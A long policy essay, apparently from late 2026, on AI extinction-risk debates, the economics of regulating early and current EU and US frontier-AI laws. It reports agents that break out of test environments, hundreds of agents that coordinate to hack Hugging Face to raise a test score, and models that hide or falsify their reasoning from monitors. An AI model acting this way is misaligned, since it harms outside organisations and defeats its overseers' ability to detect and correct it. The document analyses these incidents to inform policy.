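Several of the sceptics' reasons now look weak. In 2015 Atkinson cited the modest abilities of thermostats and Watson, which were fair examples of that year's machines but a poor guide to the next ten years. Ng inferred from poor machine translation that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, yet the models now proving theorems are large neural networks trained on data, like those Ng was building. Atkinson's joke that we would be lucky to get a machine able to make a sandwich has held up better. General-purpose household robots remain limited, as the Center for Data Innovation noted in September, even though a machine has already proved the Riemann hypothesis.

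Most of the forecasts have not been proved wrong, because their deadlines are still ahead. None of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within a decade, and the decade ended in March 2026 without it. The two-thirds who chose "more than 25 years" cannot be proved right before 2041. Holdren and Smith thought general AI very unlikely within twenty years, which runs to 2036. Mills reports that even the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect across a wide range of fields, so nobody can say that these forecasts have already failed.

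Large language models largely show two of the signs that researchers gave the White House. They replace many separate methods with one and handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, so officials who planned to wait for a sign have had at least two.

In December 2025, Castro described today's AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". That claim needed revising sooner than the others, because seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

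### Castro's five conditions in December 2026

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, had already compared a similar chain with the evidence. Its three links were an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster; superintelligence; and a fatal mismatch between the system's goals and ours. El Louadi concluded in November 2025 that none had been observed. Castro's list is more detailed, and a year later the result is more mixed.

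**Vastly greater capability.** Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research have shocked the companies' own researchers. AI is vastly more capable than it was in 2015, but its abilities are uneven compared with people's, as the limits of household robots show. A model that is good at AI research could help to build a better one, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin, but nothing Mills reports shows that AI is already improving itself faster and faster.

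AI models can pursue objectives that conflict with human interests. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. As models improve, they also get better at earning the reward in ways the developers did not want. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) explains that hundreds of agents coordinated on a message board and hacked Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test. Their developers had asked for a good score, but the agents pursued it at another company's expense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the most severe case his company had seen.

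That is a real conflict with human interests, though a small one. Nobody has found an AI system with an independent goal of eliminating humanity. A powerful enough system might not need that goal to cause a catastrophe, since it could do enormous damage while pursuing something as ordinary as a test score, but no system has come close to showing this on a large scale. Some of the misbehaviour looks more oblivious than hostile. In July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The model told a Philadelphia police site that it might have information about an unsolved murder, and the site marked the tip as spam.

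**Autonomy and access to resources.** The record changed more in this area than in any other during 2026. *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, an Associated Press chronology (Ortutay, 2026), lists agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's models got into three organisations, Google's into three companies and Meta's into one. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for danger, has announced a serious containment failure.

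These cases differ in how much the agents did on their own initiative. Anthropic had told its models to break into a machine as part of a fictional exercise, and they broke into real ones. Meta said a mistake in its test setup let the model reach the internet. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated but found their own way out. None of the incidents in the timeline involves an agent that earned its own money, secured lasting computing power or kept running after its developer had stopped it. An agent trying to survive would need to do at least some of these things.

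**Failure to detect or contain.** People did find out about these incidents, but often late. Four of them have known dates:

| Developer | What its agents reached | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October |

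A company may know about an incident long before it tells anyone, so these gaps show how long disclosure took and give only an upper limit on the time to detection. Google spoke about its incident after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Anthropic, however, found its three break-ins only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The rate was reassuringly low, at about one in 47,000 runs, though nobody noticed the break-ins at the time, which is less reassuring.

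Mills reported that by late September the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of further incidents, ranging from dodging safeguards to trying to get around monitors. That total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately provoked the models, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs designed so that it could not finish the task without escaping, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary use.

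A greater worry is that monitoring may be getting weaker. Developers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act. Mills's sources said in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no rates. If the sources are right, though, a clean record will become weaker evidence of safety, because more incidents could go undetected.

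**Overcoming the remaining constraints.** Agents have defeated particular technical barriers, but not institutions. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 26 September, and two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Both decisions took effect, and no system in Ortutay's timeline prevented its developer from switching it off. There is also no sign that agents have the physical reach needed to kill billions of people. ITIF's description of the most dire risks as "speculative" still fits this condition better than the others.

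Castro's chain also leaves out a route to catastrophe that doesn't depend on AI having bad objectives. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, noted that in September Anthropic published a report on criminals and state-backed groups who had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. A terrorist using AI supplies the hostile objective and can also supply much of the autonomy and physical reach. So even if Castro's whole chain is very unlikely, it doesn't follow that an AI catastrophe is too.

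### What the insiders believe

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI for more than two years before moving to Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he warned that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger backed the warning and put the risk at more than 10 per cent, although he judged current models low-risk and feared future ones.

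Hubinger's number was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk at up to 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei at a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates cannot be averaged, because some people who give such figures mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. The same article says that no scientific method exists for working out the odds.

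Paul Christiano's warning is harder to attribute to habit. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected the technology to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Given his earlier optimism, he has probably seen something that changed his mind, though the rest of us can't inspect it.

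More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that, by 24 November, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

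In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, gave two reasons why people keep building something they think might kill everyone: commercial incentives, and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. Many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Barrett calls the chief executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves. Such motives may explain some of what executives say. They explain what Mills's sources say less well, because several of those sources accused the same executives of losing touch with the danger.

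Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, offers a more useful way to weigh the testimony. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that Coxon could testify to what colleagues think, but regarded some of Coxon's claims as speculation outside Coxon's expertise. On this view, insiders are good witnesses to what unreleased models do in tests, but much weaker witnesses to whether humanity will survive until 2030. Marcus's assurance that viewers need not worry about that scenario also rests on a personal probability, though a very low one.

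### Security lapses or early warnings

Sceptics attribute the incidents of 2026 to bad security. They argue that companies gave hacking tools to software built to be persistent, reduced its safeguards, and ran it in badly sealed test environments, so the results should not have surprised the companies. They see the remedy as ordinary engineering, such as better isolation and closer monitoring. Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, and security researchers agree that simple fixes would have prevented parts of it.

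This explains the Meta case almost completely, and much of what happened at Anthropic and Google. It explains less about Hugging Face, because bad isolation let the agents leave but doesn't explain why hundreds of them cooperated in attacking an unrelated company. AI executives and safety researchers also told Mills that blocking routes one at a time often fails, since a resourceful model may find one that no person thought of. Engineers face much the same problem with determined human intruders, and they cope by accepting some break-ins, which is tolerable for a statistics portal but would not be for a system capable of mass killing.

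If careless testing caused the incidents, they should become rarer as companies repair their test environments, even while the models improve, whereas incidents caused by greater capability should continue despite the repairs. Every dated intrusion in Ortutay's list took place between May and July, but the lack of later ones may not mean that incidents have become rarer. The timeline ends on 10 October and could easily have missed intrusions in August and September, because three of the four in the table took between two and a half and four months or more to become public.

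Some sceptics of extreme AI risks support regulation, which people in Washington who share their doubts might not expect. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls superintelligence a fairy tale. He thinks the laboratories are too committed to superintelligence to reform themselves, so he now advocates intervention. Barrett, who finds the talk of extinction overdone, wants Congress to start with small, concrete rules, partly so that it will know how to design drastic ones if it ever needs them.

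## When waiting costs more than acting early

Barrett's small first rules are a way to learn before doing anything drastic. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. They compare what a government gains by deciding later, when it knows more, with what it may lose in the meantime. This comparison can be used to judge whether it is too early to regulate, but the answer depends on estimates of those gains and losses.

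### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can dam a valley and earn 20 from the electricity. The valley may also contain a plant that yields a medicine worth 30. Botanists put the chance at one in two and will know for certain in ten years. If the government had to decide now, it should build the dam, because preserving the valley is worth only 15 on average. If it waits, it can keep the valley and earn 30 if the plant is there, or build the dam late and earn 18 if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 24 on average, 4 more than building the dam today.

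The extra 4 is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. It exists because nobody can restore the valley after flooding it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that option value matters even to a planner who cares only about average results, and Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea for companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company cannot recover money spent on a specialised factory, so it should often hold off building one if the expected profit is slim.

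*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applied this reasoning to companies deciding when to install AI. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, found that faster progress can be a reason to wait, because a system installed today may get only part of next year's improvement. A company can also run a pilot to learn at little cost before committing to the full system. Greater uncertainty makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can still decide against the full system if what it learns is unfavorable.

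The option-value argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so opponents of early AI rules can also use it if laws are hard to repeal. A legislature that writes detailed requirements for today's chatbots may be stuck with them after the technology has changed, which is a reason to wait. But nobody can undo a catastrophe either, which is a reason to hold back the technology.

Some laws are easier to change than others. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares how four sets of AI rules can change. President Trump revoked the 2023 White House executive order on AI in January 2025, fifteen months after it was issued. The EU's AI Act will be much harder to amend, though it lets officials update some provisions. A legislature can also give a law an expiry date. Some of the damage from a bad law is permanent, such as the deaths of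 patients waiting for a medicine it delayed, but the law itself can still be repealed.

A government's delay is also hard to treat as an option. Tewari cites earlier research finding that a delay counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A company that postpones buying software meets all three conditions. But a government that postpones regulating advanced AI does not have a limited downside if a catastrophe may come first, and its right to act later is of little use if the legislature cannot act in time.

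David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer while it is new, when nobody yet knows which way to steer it. By the time people understand its effects, companies have built factories around it, workers have trained for it and customers rely on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a version of this problem.

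Similarly, military needs shaped early choices of nuclear reactor design, and later developers kept building on those designs when others might have been safer or more efficient. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That advice counts against both an elaborate licensing code and letting hospitals or power grids become dependent on a system that nobody knows how to remove.

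### A worked example

Suppose there is a chance *p* that the danger from advanced AI is real, in which case the harm would be 1,000. If the government passes rules today, they cost 10 and remove four-fifths of the risk, so the expected total cost is 10 + 200*p*.

The government can also wait, which costs nothing unless the danger is real. If it is real, a warning arrives in time with probability *q*, and the government then passes rules that cost 15 and prevent all the harm. If no warning arrives in time, it suffers the full 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is *p*(1,000 − 985*q*).

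| Chance the danger is real | Acting now | Waiting, 20% chance of a timely warning | Waiting, 50% chance | Waiting, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.0 | 16.1 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 30.0 | 80.3 | 50.8 | 21.2 |

When *p* is 2 per cent, waiting costs less than acting early if *q*, the chance of a timely warning, exceeds about 30 per cent. When *p* is 10 per cent, *q* has to exceed about 71 per cent. If *p* is below 1.25 per cent, the government should wait even if it is sure to get no warning. Even if the danger is certain, waiting costs less when *q* exceeds about 80 per cent, because the late rules work better than the early ones.

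These formulas do not include the date of the harm. The date matters mainly because a distant danger often leaves more time for a warning to arrive and for a legislature to respond. But a danger thirty years away that gives no sign until the last month leaves no more time to respond than one that arrives next month. A government that monitors well and can act quickly may therefore have a better case for waiting to act on a near danger than an ill-prepared government has for waiting to act on a distant one.

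The example leaves out discounting, the practice of giving future costs less weight than present ones. At 3 per cent a year, harm of 1,000 in thirty years counts as about 412 today. If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance of a warning then needs to exceed only about 57 per cent to justify waiting, and if *p* is 2 per cent, waiting is better whatever the chance of a warning. So distance itself has some effect, although many philosophers reject discounting deaths merely because they are in the future. Waiting now looks better still if the government would really reconsider in ten years.

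Early rules may also be wrong, as Cochrane expects. If there is an even chance that they do nothing, they leave 600 of the harm on average, and at *p* = 10 per cent waiting is better once the chance of a timely warning exceeds about 30 per cent. Doubts about whether rules work can therefore matter as much as doubts about whether the danger is real.

Some rules make a warning more likely without preventing any harm themselves. Suppose *p* is 2 per cent, *q* is 30 per cent, and a duty to report incidents costs 1 and raises *q* to 60 per cent. Waiting with the reporting duty then costs about 9.2, while acting fully and waiting without the duty each cost about 14. Casper and his colleagues recommend such rules, and on this arithmetic someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could support them too.

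The example also assumes that the cost of late rules stays at 15, which Kolt and his co-authors give a reason to doubt. They study AI as a complex system, in which many connected parts affect each other and a small fault can spread. They argue that in such systems the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early action only add up. An outbreak that doubles every week is 32 times as large after five weeks, whereas five weeks of precautions cost about five times as much as one. If the cost of late rules doubled every month, it would rise from 15 to 960 in six months, and by then the rules would save almost nothing.

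They conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening a safety standard when interim test results reveal a dangerous ability. They also point out that the case for strong measures may weaken over time even as the evidence improves. For example, closing a border achieves little after a virus has crossed it.

Kolt and colleagues limit the argument to risks that spread fast through connected systems. It fits AI agents that can copy a successful attack from one network to the next, or a fault in one model that thousands of companies use, but it fits poorly for a sealed system in one factory. The costs of early action can also compound if a rule slows economic growth. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year instead of 3 is about a quarter poorer after thirty years than it would have been. An extra test before release is unlikely to slow growth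 that much, but a long moratorium might.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Daron Acemoglu, who signed the economists' statement of July 2026, had already built a formal model of the choice with his MIT colleague Todd Lensman. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), they asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. They assumed that the harm would grow with the technology's abilities, and that some industries that adopted it could not go back to their old methods.

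In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If so, the disaster arrives after twenty years on average, and half the industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, so the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent after twenty such years and about 3 per cent after forty. An industry should adopt the technology when the gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop.

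The best policy on these figures is to adopt the technology very slowly. Full adoption takes about forty years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost sixty if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. The better technology should spread more slowly because it would also do more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. This result holds only when the damage in an industry exceeds what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

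Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a tax on its use, set separately for each industry, and a simpler policy that lets low-risk industries adopt it freely while high-risk ones wait. Both policies require officials to know roughly where the worst harm would occur.

The recommended start is slow largely because the model assumes that the new technology begins no better than the old one, so society gives up almost nothing by forgoing it in the early years. AI was already useful by 2024, and the recommended adoption would be faster if the model gave the new technology a large initial advantage. The model also covers industries that use a technology, not laboratories that develop it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and slower adoption by banks or schools would not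 have stopped them.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, challenged a different assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumed instead that some harms appear only in real use. A regulator who delays such a technology also delays finding out whether it is safe.

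His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, and with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If everyone uses AI in the first period, everyone knows by the second whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. Using AI is worthwhile when *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* is greater than zero, where the discount factor *δ* sets how much the second period counts.

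Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 5, the chance of damage is 30 per cent and both periods count equally. Allowing AI in the first period produces an average loss of 0.5. But there is a 70 per cent chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which adds 0.7 on average. The total is 0.2, so a regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period should still allow it.

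The advice changes if adoption cannot be undone. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best speed of adoption in the first period, compared with the best speed for a regulator who will learn nothing. "Optimist" means someone who expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage.

| Where the evidence comes from | If adoption can be undone | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Go faster | Optimists go slower; pessimists may go faster |
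| Laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Optimists go slower; pessimists do not change |

Gans said that fears of catastrophe mainly concern a more general AI than today's, and he wrote mostly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity. His argument suits those subjects. A school, for example, can try an AI tutor for a year and drop it if pupils learn less, and no laboratory test would show how pupils behave over that year. The argument suits catastrophic risks only if smaller failures come first, as they did in 2026. Companies found many of those failures in their own tests, which suggests that laboratories can find some dangers before release, although models have become better at recognising tests.

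Gans also warned that the prospect of regulation can slow innovation. He cited Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after courts seemed likely to extend product liability to them. But liability applies after harm occurs, so this is evidence that waiting to regulate does not spare inventors legal uncertainty.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for a policy that performs best under the least favourable kind. The best scientists and laboratories may know more than the regulator, but they want to develop the technology further, so they have little reason to report their doubts honestly. The paper proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a firm limit on how much experimentation anyone may do. The government can set both without relying on what the companies tell it.

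### How much danger growth can justify

Atkinson's 2016 case for AI depended on the losses from slower growth. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has worked out how much extinction risk could be worth accepting to avoid such losses. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with a simple model in which AI raises consumption growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society has to decide how many years to keep using it.

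American officials value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of extinction therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain from 10 per cent growth. A 2 per cent chance costs 12 per cent, which is more than that gain, so society should stop at once.

If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the right time to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is higher when the value falls faster.

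| Coefficient | Years of rapid growth | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a coefficient of 2 or more, even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. An AI that also helps people live longer can justify a much larger risk, since longer lives are the same kind of benefit as the lives at stake. Medicine is therefore a stronger argument for fast development than income per head, and Castro uses it when complaining that AI will arrive too late to improve people's health care.

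Jones calls the 1 and 2 per cent figures "completely made up", but they determine the result, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can choose between them. The simple model also lets society only continue or stop, not pay to make AI safer or wait to learn more.

Two years later Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took AI development as given and asked what society should pay for safety. He began with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If officials value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

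For his main estimate, he assumes that the chance of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On those assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade, or about half as much if the risk is 0.5 per cent. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was justified, which for the United States would be nearly $300 billion a year. These estimates don't include the value of future generations.

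The estimate still needs a probability of extinction, but a fairly small one is enough to justify spending. The result depends as much on whether the spending would reduce the risk. When Jones combined a low risk with ineffective spending, the best amount to spend was sometimes zero. The model also doesn't address regulation, so a government could accept all of it and pay for research without imposing any duties on companies.

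### What a delay has to produce

Dario Amodei and others who want to slow frontier development argue that safety researchers would use the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked how productive that research would have to be. Gan imagined a regulator who promises to limit the chance of catastrophe in any month. The regulator also promises to limit how late any new ability may arrive, because a rival country could overtake a laboratory that paused for too long.

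The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supposes that a laboratory working at full speed needs 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. It puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control during those 18 months at 75 per cent, and estimates that the leading country has room for about a year's delay.

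Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The laboratory has at most 30 months (18 plus the year of delay). So if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

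Gan found a policy that works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then develops its models along the original path, twelve months late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. At 69 per cent, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

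Gan also tested the idea that it is better to pause later, when more capable AI can help with safety research, as Castro expects. If research stays equally productive and early findings remain useful, a one-year pause does the most good if it starts immediately. Waiting until about month nine is better only if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early findings stop applying to later models. Even then, the later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than an immediate one.

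Other results should worry people who favour slowing down. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for development raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running each dangerous model. A monthly limit on risk can also sound stricter than it is. The limit in this scenario, about 5 per cent for the whole industry, would permit a total risk of up to 77 per cent over 30 months.

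The 75 per cent figure is a judgement, and many researchers would reject it as far too high. Starting from 5 or 10 per cent does not change the productivity that the two promises require, but only because Gan tightens the monthly limit in proportion. The model also assumes that laboratories obey and that outside assessors can measure the danger, although nobody can measure it yet. The effect of a month of safety research on the chance of catastrophe has not been measured either.

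### What each side has to defend

Someone who wants to wait has to argue that the danger is very unlikely, that a warning will probably come in time, or that early rules would not work. Castro, who rejects any numerical estimate of the risk, cannot easily make the first argument. Cochrane relies on the other two. His prediction that there will be time to learn is a claim that *q* is high.

The EU took a long time to pass its AI Act, and several intrusions in 2026 were disclosed late. Both are evidence against a high *q*. *q* would be higher if an agency already had the powers that McAfee's fast response requires.

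Supporters of early rules have to show that the rules would reduce the danger. The four-fifths reduction in the worked example was an assumption, and nobody has shown that licences or audits would reduce the danger from advanced AI by anything like that much. Supporters of a pause also have to explain what researchers would achieve during it. A reporting duty is easier to defend, since it only has to make a timely warning more likely.

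Both sides also need a figure for what rules cost, which is easier to find than the others because companies already have to comply with some rules.

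## What AI rules require and what they cost

Most of the duties now in force for the most capable AI models are closer in cost to filing a form than to complying with a ban. People who call AI rules premature usually assume the rules would be expensive, as a ban would be.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes a few duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different kinds of task. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, developers of these models must:

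- test them, including by simulating attacks, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the models and the hardware they run on against intruders.

A company can release a model without the Commission's approval. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases, the office may ask the company to withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

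The office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". It is also small, with 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, affect many more companies. The EU has postponed most of these rules until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

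### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI models, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

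A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it will recognise and reduce such risks, and then follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must normally also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

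SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be, so a developer could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

New York started with a different bill. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators rewrote the bill to follow California's law, and the resulting *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires large ones to file details of their ownership, and charges them for the office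 that supervises them. In May 2026 a state senator introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require officials to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

The table compares these laws with SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold, in operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26, costing over $100 million |
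| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | AI Office may examine the model | Developer explains how it uses them | Developer explains how it uses them | Annual audit |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer under SB 53, and a smaller share for bigger ones. The fine can't be a large part of what the law costs these companies, but it may be too small to make them obey.

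### What the new laws missed

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, called that a mistake. The break-in fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which for most kinds of incident requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can qualify without such harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

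SB 1047 might have done better, because its definition of an incident didn't require anyone to have been hurt. A model acting on its own, without a user's request, counted if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued over whether the Hugging Face attack met that condition.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead went to court, suing OpenAI on 15 November 2026 and alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and calls it a public nuisance, as the Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Thierer could cite the case as evidence that governments already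 have remedies. But the case began four months after the attack, and a company that has to guess what a court will later call a nuisance also faces legal costs.

The European Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act in August, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their break-ins. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office was asking developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use.

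On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law, and there is a dispute over whether the law applies at all.

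The reading that favours the companies relies on the text of the Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, likewise takes the Act to cover only models on the EU market. There is also a policy reason for the exemption, since a company might test less if testing a dangerous ability could bring a fine.

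Supporters of a broader reading reply that the exemption ends earlier. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that it covers only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company, so a model that staff already use for their work would no longer qualify. Apollo also points out that another exemption protects research models only if the developer built and uses them for the "sole purpose" of science. The Commission's guidance, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, counts some models as placed on the market because they are used in internal processes.

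OpenAI said in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face case, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). This helps OpenAI if the model was purely experimental, but it helps the Commission if staff also used the model for ordinary work.

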